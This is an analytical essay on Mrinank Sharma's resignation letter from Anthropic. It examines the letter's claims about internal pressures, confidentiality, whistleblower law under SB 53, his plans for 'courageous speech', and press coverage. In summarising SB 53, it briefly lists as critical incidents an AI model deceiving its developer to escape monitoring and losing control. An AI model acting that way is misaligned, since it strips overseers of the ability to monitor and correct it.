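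This example simplifies real decisions. Some are far more dangerous than others, one bad decision can lead to the next, and people learn from near misses. Power can also reduce risk. Ord points out that without technology humanity would eventually succumb to a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact. The 0.1% is also not a fixed property of a technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The example is compatible with this view, since wiser people would reduce the chance of disaster per decision.

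### Objections and replies

Neither wisdom nor the capacity to affect the world has a unit, so nobody can check whether they are growing "in equal measure", though the phrase still makes sense as a direction to move in. Sharma's research offers a partial answer, because he and his colleagues broke down a similarly vague idea, empowerment, into tests of beliefs, value judgments and actions, and researchers can look for evidence on each. But a terrorist who understands the facts, sincerely wants to kill people and acts accordingly would pass all three tests, and few people would call him wise. Ord avoids this problem by estimating the risk directly, although his figures are guesses.

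Perhaps the world has enough wisdom but is short of institutions and coordination. The head of an AI company may know that a race is dangerous and still take part, because dropping out alone would only give rivals the lead. Amodei's argument against slowing down has this form. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who is wise but so slow that he needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

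How much this counts against Sharma depends on what wisdom includes. Ord treats coordination as part of it, so he could accept the point and keep his argument. The problem is more serious for Temple, who expects better values to lead to better institutions, because rival companies could share all their values and still not trust one another to stop. Sharma had worked on internal transparency mechanisms at Anthropic, so he evidently thought institutions mattered too.

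One of Ord's examples suggests that people need both. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain, who was out of radio contact and thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any of the three other submarines in the group. By chance, this one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain needed too. Arkhipov refused and talked the captain into surfacing, and his good judgment mattered because the rules gave him a veto.

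A third complaint is that Sharma recommends no action. He doesn't say who should become wiser or how, and a company or government could agree with the sentence and change nothing. In his defence, he was saying goodbye to colleagues, and he did conclude that he himself should leave and write.

Time is a more serious difficulty. Temple wants to change a whole culture's worldview and speaks of the next few generations. Amodei wrote in January that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be only one or two years away. Ord's answer to such worries is that people must start now because wisdom takes time to gain, but on Amodei's timetable even an immediate start could be too late.

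### The calls to slow capability instead

If wisdom can't grow that quickly, the alternative is to gain power more slowly. Amodei (2026) came to a version of this view by September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons was the speed of AI progress since about the summer. In November he still called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

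In the numerical example, a slowdown spreads the 1,000 decisions over more years. This postpones the danger, but it reduces the total risk only if people use the extra years to make each decision safer. Amodei recognizes this when he says that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A slowdown therefore depends on the kind of growth in wisdom that Sharma wanted. Sharma's letter did not call for a slowdown, but Amodei, his former chief executive, called for one seven months later.

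## What did the letter allege about Anthropic, and what did it leave out?

In the letter, Sharma complains in general terms that people who work at Anthropic are under constant pressure to put aside what matters most, but doesn't say where the pressure comes from or whether anyone has given in to it. The letter contains no claim that the company did, or failed to do, anything specific that outsiders could check.

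### The two sentences on values and pressures

Sharma says he has seen in himself, in the organization and in society how hard it is to live by one's values. He adds an explanation only for the organization, where he says "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

Sharma makes two claims here. The first is that living by one's values is hard, which he says of himself and everyone else, not just Anthropic. The second is that there are pressures inside the company. He doesn't say they are stronger there than at other AI companies, or than in a hospital or a newspaper, but he did choose to mention them.

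The words "constantly" and "throughout my time here" describe a lasting condition, so Sharma is probably not alluding to a single crisis in the weeks before he left. They also fit badly with the interpretation in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*, that Anthropic had changed for the worse. Sharma doesn't describe an earlier time when the company was closer to its principles, and he joined about two years after its founding, so he had no first-hand experience of its earliest days.

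The "we" in the sentence includes Sharma, and the pressure he describes could also cover the executives. He doesn't divide the company into managers who apply pressure and researchers who suffer it.

Sharma doesn't say where the pressures come from. Staff feel them inside the organization, but they could start with investors, customers, competitors or governments, as well as with managers or researchers' own wish to see their work released. The remedy would depend on the source, because a company can change an unreasonable deadline but can't end competition between AI developers by itself.

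He also doesn't say what "matters most". Safety is the obvious guess, since he led a safety research team, but in the letter he also shows concern for openness within the company and for the humanity of people who use AI assistants. His colleagues might also have disagreed about which decisions put safety aside. Someone who accepts Amodei's argument that holding back only gives other companies the lead might think a quick release serves safety, while a colleague might think the same release sacrifices it. Sharma writes as if people at Anthropic know what matters most, but outsiders can't tell whether they agreed.

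Finally, people can face pressure and resist it. "Set aside" is also milder than "abandon", since people may return to what they set aside. The phrase could describe either a researcher who postpones a slow safety experiment for a week to meet a deadline or a company that skips the experiment and releases the model anyway.

### How the complaint fits with the praise

Earlier in the letter, Sharma praises his colleagues for "a willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". If he meant this, he can't have thought that they always gave in to the pressures. The same paragraph refers to "such a challenging situation", so he had already hinted at the difficulty while thanking them for how they dealt with it. Together, the two passages describe well-meaning people in a hard position.

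The praise may be partly politeness, as in most farewell letters. But he didn't need to commend his colleagues' moral courage if he thought they lacked it. He could have thanked them only for their kindness and intelligence.

However, Sharma praises intentions more than results. He writes of a willingness, a sincere desire and an aspiration to contribute with integrity, but he doesn't say that the company made the right decisions. A person can consider their colleagues kind, brilliant and sincere and still believe the company is making a grave mistake. The praise is therefore good evidence that Sharma didn't regard his colleagues as cynical, but much weaker evidence that he approved of what Anthropic did.

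Two phrases outside the passage on pressures also contain a trace of criticism. Sharma says he is proud of trying "to help us live our values" through internal transparency mechanisms, which implies that the company needed help. He also wants to contribute in a way that feels "fully in my integrity", which suggests that his work at Anthropic had not fully felt that way. The second phrase may be more about him than the company, because in the same sentence he says he wants to make more use of his particular gifts, and he goes on to discuss writing and poetry.

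### What Sharma left out

Sharma describes no incident at Anthropic and accuses no one. The only colleagues he names are the three to whom he once read a poem. He mentions no model launches and only one product decision, putting the bioterrorism defences into use, which he is glad about. He doesn't say that anyone broke a law or the Responsible Scaling Policy, deceived the public or the staff, or overruled a safety recommendation.

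The letter doesn't mention money, investors or rival companies either. Many people would think of these first to explain pressure at an AI company, and they may be right.

He also doesn't ask Anthropic to do anything, such as delay a model, publish a document or change a rule, and he doesn't urge his colleagues to leave.

Sharma's statement that people constantly face pressures can't be tested the way an allegation could. If he had written, for example, that Anthropic released a certain model before finishing an assessment its own policy required, readers could have looked up the policy, the release date and the published assessment, and the company could have produced records to show that he was wrong. He made no claim of this kind.

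South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), a commentary published three days after the letter, reached a similar conclusion: "It does not accuse. It laments." CNN described Sharma's references to Anthropic as vague and reported that he didn't say why he was leaving. The last point is slightly too strong. He gives reasons, including his integrity, his gifts and the questions he wants to pursue, but he doesn't name an event that led to the decision.

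These omissions aren't denials. Sharma doesn't say whether Anthropic kept all its promises or broke any, so the letter doesn't support either clearing the company or condemning it.

### How strong a claim the words support

People have drawn claims of very different strength from the letter's sentence about pressures. The weakest is that the pressures exist. A stronger one is that people at Anthropic have sometimes given in to them and put aside something important. The strongest is that the company betrayed its values.

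| Claim | What would be needed to show it | Support in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure exists | Staff who say they have felt it | Sharma says so directly |
| Pressure sometimes wins | At least one case in which someone gave way on something important | He seems to imply it, but gives no case |
| Anthropic betrayed its values | A value or promise, and a company decision that broke it | None |

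The first claim rests on Sharma's own testimony, and there is little reason to doubt it. He worked at the company for two and a half years and had no obvious motive to invent it in a letter to people who would have known it was false. But it is the least informative claim, since people at almost any ambitious organization could say the same.

It is reasonable to infer that people at Anthropic sometimes gave in to pressure. People usually learn how hard something is by watching others struggle with it, and someone who had only seen his colleagues succeed would probably not have described it as hard. Sharma also says he saw the difficulty in himself, which sounds like an admission that he sometimes fell short. If so, he probably meant that the organization did too. But he doesn't say how often this happened or how much it mattered, and the lapses might have been as small as nobody raising an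 awkward question in a meeting.

The letter's wording doesn't support the claim that Anthropic betrayed its values. A company betrays its values when it makes a choice that conflicts with them, but Sharma doesn't describe any choice Anthropic made or say that it acted against a particular value.

Sharma's decision to give up an important and presumably well-paid job shows that he was serious, but it doesn't show what he was serious about, or that something was badly wrong at Anthropic. He also gives other reasons for leaving in the letter. He says that he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic, and he wanted to write and perhaps study poetry, an interest that went back well before he left. Many people leave a job for a mixture of such reasons, and the letter doesn't show how much workplace pressure contributed to his decision.

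### Footnote 2 and the two documents

Footnote 2 is the best reason to think that Sharma had something more definite in mind. It concerns two internal documents that he says confidentiality agreements stop him from sharing. One is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the other is *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*.

The footnote shows that Sharma had already written about the pressures at length inside the company, so the letter was not the first time he raised the subject. He also wanted outsiders to read what he had written, which suggests that he wasn't being vague simply for literary effect.

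Both titles sound like proposals, one about planning and the other about strengthening something that already exists. The second resembles the "internal transparency mechanisms" he says he is proud of, and the word "accountability" suggests that he wanted decision-makers to answer to someone for what they did. Neither title sounds like a dossier of misconduct, but a proposal to strengthen accountability may well begin with examples of where it failed, and a sober title would make sense for a paper meant to persuade managers.

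"Ambiguous" worlds may be ones in which nobody can tell whether a model has become dangerous. Anthropic described a similar problem on 10 February, the day after Sharma left. It wrote that ruling out one of its capability thresholds for its newest model was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", South First reported. A company under pressure might be tempted to settle such doubts in its own favour. But this is only a guess from a title, and Sharma may have had different ambiguities in mind.

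Some of the letter's first readers may have known more. A colleague who had read the documents could have taken the sentence about pressures as a reminder of a particular debate within the company. Outsiders lacked that context and had to supply their own.

#### What his silence shows

Sharma did not mention any wrongdoing, but this is much weaker evidence that he saw none than it would be without the confidentiality agreements.

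Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 safety researchers leave companies like Anthropic and write farewell letters, and that 20 of them have seen a serious breach of safety rules. If all are free to speak, perhaps 12 of the 20 mention the breach. Of the 88 letters that mention none, 8 come from people who saw one. A letter's silence is then reassuring, because it lowers the chance that its writer saw a breach from 20% to 9%. But if confidentiality agreements keep all but one of the 20 quiet, 19 of the 99 letters that mention no breach come from people who saw one, so silence lowers the chance only from 20% to about 19%.

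The same example shows why the footnote isn't evidence of a hidden scandal. All 100 researchers are under confidentiality agreements, including the 80 who saw no breach. An AI company has ordinary reasons to keep internal papers private, such as security and trade secrets, so Sharma couldn't have published his documents even if they contained nothing embarrassing. He did go out of his way to mention them, which suggests he had more to say, but that may have been a set of ideas for running the company better.

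A confidentiality agreement could explain why the letter gives no incidents, names or decisions, but it doesn't easily explain the lack of any overall verdict or demand. Such an agreement forbids disclosing internal information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism. Sharma could have written that he thought AI companies were moving too fast, or that Anthropic should slow down, without revealing anything confidential. Leaving out a verdict or demand was therefore more of a choice, which makes it slightly better evidence that he didn't want to condemn the company, at least in that letter.

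Other former employees spoke publicly about Anthropic. Ivan Vendrov, who worked there in 2022 and 2023, published dialogues and scenes from that time in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He says he changed identifying details and favoured personal moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Others made open accusations in September 2026. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) covered Jacob Coxon's accusations. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blamed competition for making every leading company underinvest in safety.

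Their example doesn't prove that Sharma could have said as much as they did. His agreements may have had different terms, and nobody outside has seen them. He may also have wanted to be kind, or to wait. In the note above the letter on Substack, he wrote that he wanted to share a lot but would be silent for now because he wanted to use his voice wisely.

Neither document appears to be public. Searches for both titles in early December 2026 found no copy. Someone could have quoted from them without giving the titles, but no such quotation is known. Until one of them appears, outsiders can't tell which pressures Sharma described, what he proposed, or how Anthropic responded.

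### What he could have disclosed, and to whom

Sharma's footnote concerns disclosure to the public. He had other places to take a concern, and the rules were different for each.

#### Criticism in public

Sharma doesn't mention a non-disparagement agreement, and there is no sign that he signed one. In 2024 one of Anthropic's co-founders said publicly that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June of that year. The co-founder added that nobody had ever risked losing equity they had already earned for criticizing Anthropic.

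He also promised that people who had signed such agreements could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A critic who had seen some of the agreements said they had clearly forbidden any mention.

Even if Sharma had signed such an agreement, he had a co-founder's public promise that he could raise safety concerns. A cautious person might still have wanted that promise in a contract. The co-founder also said Anthropic would continue to honour its non-disclosure obligations. He didn't offer to release anyone from a duty to keep internal documents confidential, and that limit matters for footnote 2.

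#### Reports inside the company

Sharma could raise almost anything with colleagues or managers inside Anthropic, and the two documents show that he did raise something. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also commits the company to a formal process through which staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. An employee had said in 2024 that in practice he would post such a concern in a suitable chat channel, which suggests that at least some staff felt able to raise concerns openly.

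The formal route is narrow, however. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that Anthropic's published rules on such reports cover only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which were not public when the initiative reviewed the rules. In his sentence about pressures, Sharma describes the sort of situation in which an employee might feel that deadlines left too little time for careful work but know of no broken commitment. That employee would have nothing to report by this route.

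#### Reports to the authorities

California gave AI whistleblowers new rights shortly before Sharma left. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and protects some of their employees who report dangers. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* dates the whistleblower section to 1 January 2026, so it had been in effect for 40 days when he left.

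The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic probably counts as one. A California Assembly committee analysis listed it among the bill's supporters and called it "a frontier model developer", although this was not a legal finding. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, but a company can pass the threshold without publishing how much computing it used.

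Sharma was probably a "covered employee" too. The law defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include model theft that leads to injury or loss, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. They also include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Sharma's team developed filters to prevent models from giving that help.

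LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered, but warns that the definition is unclear and the courts may have to settle it. A company that wanted to exclude Sharma could argue that his team did research and that others were responsible for the safeguards in use. The law also doesn't say whether a covered employee keeps these protections after leaving, so his position was clearest before 9 February.

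A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules. The report can go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach. A developer may not punish the employee for reporting, or make or enforce a contract that prevents the report.

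If Sharma's documents contained evidence of such a danger, his confidentiality agreements could not lawfully have stopped him from giving that evidence to the Attorney General while he worked at Anthropic. But he could not rely on SB 53 to publish the documents on X or Substack. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Sharma's footnote is consistent with this, since it says he would like to share the documents but can't.

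SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of these rules to the government, even if SB 53 doesn't cover that employee. If pressure had led Anthropic to break its own framework in January 2026, Sharma could have reported it to the government with that protection.

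Much of what he seems to have worried about falls outside SB 53, however. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. His final study dealt with assistants that confirm delusions or make moral judgments for people. Even if the total harm from this is great, it is spread over many conversations and doesn't fit any of these categories. A general complaint about pressure at work wouldn't qualify either.

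A large developer must also provide a "reasonable" way for covered employees to report dangers anonymously within the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except any accused in the report.

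The penalties for violating these rights are weak. LawAI calculates that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A worker who suffers retaliation can also sue. Once the worker shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

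Sharma's main options at the beginning of 2026 were roughly as follows.

| Where he could take a concern | What he could take there | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and managers | Almost anything, including the two documents | Anthropic decides what to do about it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Pressure that breaks no rule doesn't count |
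| The Attorney General or a federal authority | A specific catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | He needs reasonable cause to believe it |
| The public | His opinions and published research | The agreements cover internal documents, and SB 53 doesn't clearly override them |

There is no public evidence that Sharma made a report to the authorities, but outsiders wouldn't necessarily know if he had. SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, but the information in it will be anonymized and combined.

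### Anthropic's reply

Asked about the resignation, Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work on AI safety research, and that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards.

The correction about Sharma's job is fair, and his actual role affects how much readers can infer from his letter. The head of safety would presumably have helped decide whether to release a model, so if that person had complained of pressure, it would have suggested pressure on those decisions. Sharma may have seen them only from a distance.

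But the correction doesn't address the complaint. A researcher can notice that he and his colleagues are under pressure without running the company's safety work, and a team leader may notice it sooner than an executive. In CNN's account, Anthropic didn't say whether such pressures existed, what they were, whether anyone had given in to them, or whether it had adopted any of Sharma's ideas about transparency.

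Sharma had given Anthropic no specific charge to rebut, and a denial that its staff ever felt pressure would have been hard to believe, so the statement should not be read as an admission. CNN also paraphrased the statement, so the full version may have contained more.

Anthropic could have answered more fully by letting Sharma publish the two documents with sensitive passages removed. It already publishes redacted versions of some of its own safety reports. CNN's account does not indicate that the company mentioned the documents or that anyone had asked about them.

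## What did he mean by "courageous speech", and what did he do next?

Sharma most likely meant a habit of speaking and writing honestly in his own voice, including about the dangers he saw in the world. He probably did not mean that he would expose Anthropic. He never defines the phrase, so readers must infer its meaning from the surrounding text, the poets and teachers he borrows from, and the note he later put above the letter on Substack. Some critics expected disclosures and complained that he made none. Searches found nothing he published after the Substack note, which dates from no later than about 15 February 2026.

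### The words around the phrase

Sharma writes that he hopes "to explore a poetry degree" and to devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", but he commits to neither. Some reporters made the degree sound more definite. Elliott wrote that Sharma was taking one, and the headline on Agarwal's article said he was quitting for a career in poetry. A news profile, *Who is Mrinank Sharma?*, followed the letter more closely, reporting that he hoped to explore a degree.

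He calls courageous speech a "practice" and uses the same word in the next sentence for facilitation, which means guiding groups through a conversation. Meditators use "practice" for something they do regularly and get better at over years. Few people would use the word for leaking a document or accusing an employer, which a whistleblower usually does once.

Sharma indicates what this speech would be about in the preceding sentence, where he says he feels called to writing that "engages fully with the place we find ourselves". The phrase recalls his earlier remarks about a world in peril. He adds that poetry and science both have something essential to contribute "when developing new technology". He evidently wanted to write about public matters, including technology.

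### The poets and the Zen saying

Sharma relies on other writers to explain his decision. In footnote 3 he quotes the opening of *The Journey*, from Mary Oliver's 1986 collection *Dream Work*. In the poem, a traveller sets out on a wild night while voices shout bad advice and beg for help. As the traveller leaves them behind, they hear a new voice, which they slowly recognize as their own, and they are determined to save the only life they can.

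Sharma uses only the beginning of the poem, where a person finally knows what to do and starts doing it. This lets him present leaving as something he realized he should do, without listing arguments for and against. He is very unlikely to have meant his colleagues to be the shouting voices, since he had read the poem aloud to three of them 18 months earlier and remembers the occasion fondly. But Oliver's traveller, who finds a voice by leaving, comes closer to "courageous speech" than anything else he borrows.

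He then quotes David Whyte's phrase about questions that "have no right to go away", from the end of the poem *Sometimes*. Shortly before it, Whyte describes small but frightening requests to stop what you are doing, and to stop what you are becoming while you do it. If Sharma had those lines in mind, he may have been worried about what his job was doing to him, which would fit his wish to work "fully in my integrity". But he doesn't quote them, and he may simply have liked the ending.

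The advice to "live" the questions comes from a letter Rainer Maria Rilke wrote in July 1903 to Franz Xaver Kappus, a young officer cadet who wanted to be a poet. Rilke told him to be patient with whatever was unresolved in his heart. He thought Kappus couldn't have the answers yet because he wasn't able to live them, but that he might gradually grow into them if he lived the questions. Sharma combines the two writers' ideas into a reason for leaving: some questions won't go away, a person has to live with them, and he had to do that outside Anthropic. He doesn't say what his questions are, so readers can't tell how many concern AI.

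Sharma offers the Zen saying "not knowing is most intimate" in place of a career plan. It comes from a story in the *Book of Serenity*, an old Chinese collection, in which the teacher Dizang asks a monk named Fayan why he is setting off on a pilgrimage. Fayan says he doesn't know, and Dizang answers with the saying. "Intimate" here means something like close to the truth, because a person without a fixed idea can pay attention to what is in front of them. The story suits a man leaving without a destination, but it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his paragraph, which lists several things he would like to do.

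The letter ends with *The Way It Is*, a poem William Stafford wrote in August 1993, a few weeks before he died. The poem describes a thread that doesn't change, and Sharma's use of it suggests that the same purpose runs through his safety research and his poetry, although colleagues might see only a sudden change of career. Stafford also writes that the person holding the thread has to explain it to others, but Sharma never says what his thread is.

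The passages Sharma chose are about finding one's way, and none is about confronting the powerful. Someone who planned to accuse AI companies could have quoted one of the many poets who wrote about lies and tyranny.

### Poetic truth and scientific truth

Sharma wants to place "poetic truth alongside scientific truth as equally valid ways of knowing". In footnote 4 he says he borrowed "ways of knowing" from Rob Burbea, a British meditation teacher who taught for years at Gaia House, a retreat centre in Devon, and died in 2020. In *Seeing That Frees* (2014), Burbea prefers the phrase "ways of looking". He argues that some attitude or assumption always affects how things appear to people, and that meditators can learn to change how they look and notice which ways reduce suffering.

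Thorson and Burbea (2018) recorded the podcast episode *Rob Burbea Responds* to answer questions and concerns about their previous conversation, many from a meditation forum on Reddit. Sharma doesn't say which of Burbea's teachings he has in mind, but someone who believes there are several useful ways of looking at the same thing could easily conclude that poetry and science both offer knowledge.

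"Equally valid" could mean that each is a good way to answer its own kind of question. For example, in his last study, Sharma and his colleagues counted how often people handed moral decisions to Claude, which no poem could have told them. But the count doesn't convey what it is like to realize that you have let a machine decide whether to leave your partner. A poem might, and a developer who read it might design the assistant differently.

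The phrase could also mean that a poem and a measurement have equal authority on the same question, which is much harder to defend. We have to test a filter to learn whether it stops 95% of attacks or 50%. A poem can also make a false belief attractive, and poetry has no agreed method for catching the mistake. Sharma had spent years running such tests and lists the results with pride, so he probably meant the weaker claim. He says only that both kinds of truth have something to contribute.

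### Truth-telling about AI companies, or a personal discipline?

Many readers took "courageous speech" to mean telling the public the truth about AI companies. The word "courageous" is the best evidence for this reading, because it implies risk, and a former safety researcher runs more risk by criticizing the industry than by studying poetry. Sharma had also just written about pressures at Anthropic, and in footnote 2 he says he would like to share two documents on the subject. In the Substack note he writes, "There is a lot I want to share."

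But nothing in the letter indicates that the speech would be aimed at AI companies. The sentence about pressures comes two paragraphs earlier, and Sharma doesn't return to it when he describes his plans. His only remark about technology there is that poetry and science can both help in developing it, so it seems unlikely that he was announcing a campaign against the people who develop it.

The phrase could instead mean practicing honesty in his life and his art. It appears in the same sentence as the poetry degree, and the next sentence is about coaching, community building and group work. All of these take a kind of courage. A poet may have to publish something embarrassing, and a facilitator may have to tell a group what nobody in it wants to hear.

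Sharma's Substack note supports this reading. He writes that it matters deeply to him that his words "come from a place of integrity and wholeness", and quotes the Irish writer John O'Donohue's wish that integrity of soul be "your first ideal". This standard concerns the speaker's state of mind, so it would apply equally to a poem, a conversation with a friend and testimony about Anthropic.

His research may have pushed him in the same direction, though he doesn't draw the connection himself. In his final study, some users sent lovers and relatives messages that Claude had written and then felt that the words weren't theirs. Months of studying such cases might well have led him to value speaking in his own voice.

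Sharma's Buddhist background may also help explain what he meant by "courageous speech". "Right speech" is one of the eight parts of the path the Buddha taught. In an early text, the *Abhaya Sutta*, the Buddha says he will tell people something true and beneficial even when it is unwelcome, but he chooses the right time. On that view, someone can be committed to speaking bravely and still wait. Sharma doesn't mention the text, though he does write that "our words have weight" and that he wants to use his voice wisely.

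The personal reading therefore fits the wording better, but it doesn't mean he will discuss only private matters. If he practises honesty and writes about a world in peril, he will probably have something to say about AI companies eventually. South First described the letter as "a moral resignation", in which he chose integrity over staying inside the system. That description is compatible with his criticising Anthropic later, but it doesn't commit him to doing so.

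### The complaint that he gave no specifics

Gizmodo questioned Sharma's plans on the day the letter came out. Its reporter wondered whether he would become a whistleblower or a prominent voice against reckless uses of AI, then quoted his line about poetry and courageous speech as the answer. PC Gamer called the letter a "vaguepost", internet slang for a post that hints at something important without saying what it is.

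In flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*, a security blogger defines courageous speech as "the specific true thing that costs you something". The blogger complains that Sharma did not say what the pressures were or name any compromise, so regulators and journalists had nothing to act on. The blogger thinks Sharma did things in the wrong order, because he gave up a job in which he could have said something specific and dangerous, said something vague, and then left to learn how to say things that matter. The blogger also rejects the idea that poetry is a retreat, and points to poets such as Mahmoud Darwish, who wrote under military occupation.

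The letter doesn't meet that definition. It isn't specific, and anything Sharma lost came from leaving, since he would have given up the same salary if he had said nothing. A reader who commented under his Substack note admired people "brave enough to walk away", but that is a different kind of courage from the one the blogger asks for.

Sharma's Substack note contains three replies to critics, although he doesn't present them that way. He says he hadn't expected so many people to read the letter or take an interest in it. That explains much of the letter's vagueness, since he wrote it for colleagues who already knew the company. It is a weaker excuse for the version on X, because he chose to publish the letter there and could have added a paragraph for outsiders.

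He also says that he "just wished to say goodbye honestly, lovingly". People don't usually expect evidence in a goodbye, and an honest one can leave things out. Sharma says in footnote 2 that confidentiality agreements limited what he could share. Affection for the people he was leaving might also explain why he gave no overall opinion of Anthropic.

Finally, he writes that he is entering a period of silence "as I originally intended". He had already said on X that he would return to the UK and "become invisible" for a while, so he didn't invent the plan to escape the criticism. According to flyingpenguin, he also declined to comment to Forbes. Announcing courageous speech and silence in the same week is still strange, but in the letter he hopes to take up the speech later, after a period without the "structures" of his job.

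The blogger compares Sharma unfavourably with Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the data of millions of Facebook users. Wylie named the company and the harm, breaking a non-disclosure agreement to do so. But he left in 2014 and did not go public under his own name until 2018, so judging him by what he said in the week he left would have been a mistake.

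The critics are right that Sharma could have been blunter without revealing secrets. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that another researcher left Anthropic with that warning in September 2026, and that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. If Sharma held a similar opinion in February, he chose not to put it in the letter.

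### What he did after leaving

The Substack note is Sharma's latest public statement found in searches in early December 2026. In it he quotes a line from his earlier piece *Prayer*, and he doesn't say whether he accepted any of the invitations to podcasts and news programmes. He signs off with "You'll hear from me soon."

About a dozen searches of the web, news and research papers found no later essay, interview, talk or new paper from him. The searches didn't cover his X account or Substack archive, where he is most likely to have written something, so they don't show that he stayed silent for the rest of the year. His study of disempowerment appeared at ICML after he left, but he had finished that work at Anthropic.

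The searches also found no sign that he had started a poetry degree, but this is weak evidence that he hadn't, because universities don't publish lists of their students. Most British courses begin in the autumn, so if he applied after moving back, he could have been only a few months into one by December.

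## How did journalists and commentators read the letter?

Most news reports treated the letter as a warning about AI, and several added that Sharma had accused Anthropic of giving up its principles for commercial success. Both readings go beyond what he wrote, since he described several connected crises and never mentioned money. Other commentators saw the letter as a statement of conscience, a hint too vague to be useful, or a sign of government pressure on AI companies. Reading it as a statement of conscience fits the wording best, though it explains the least about Anthropic.

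Searches in early December 2026 found no public assessment of the letter by a former colleague or a named AI safety researcher, apart from Ethan Perez's praise for Sharma's work. Former colleagues and safety researchers are the people best placed to correct a misreading.

### How many people saw it

Sharma's post had roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts after 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Later that week it had more than 7 million views, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. *The World Is In Peril* (Rubacek, 2026), an opinion piece that a blog reposted on 23 February, gives a figure of more than 14 million. One person can view a post several times, so these figures are not counts of readers.

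The later figures change how the letter compares with other resignations. Lichtenberg compares Sharma's 1 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and more than 100 million for Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. The figure for Sharma, which makes his letter look minor, covers only two days. If Rubacek's count of 14 million is right, the letter had more than twice as many views as Leike's post and about a seventh as many as Coxon's. Rubacek is not the most careful source, and wrongly says that the letter opens with "the world is in peril", which comes more than 200 words in. Still, 14 million is believable for a post that had passed 7 million in its first week.

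A large audience doesn't make a claim more credible. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. This could happen with an interpretation of the letter, and some outlets did repeat one another's versions of it.

### A warning about AI

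Many outlets presented Sharma as one of several insiders raising the alarm. CNN (2026) included him in a wave of researchers and executives who were "loudly ringing the alarm bell" as they left, and Tech Brew (2026) called it "loud quitting". The subheading of The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* identifies his worry as the dangers of AI. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) more carefully attributes the peril only "in part" to advances in AI.

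Sharma named AI first among the dangers, and he had spent his time at Anthropic trying to reduce them, but he wrote that the danger was "not just from AI". He didn't say that AI was advancing too fast, that a particular model was dangerous or that anyone should slow down. A reader who knew only the headlines would probably expect at least one of these claims.

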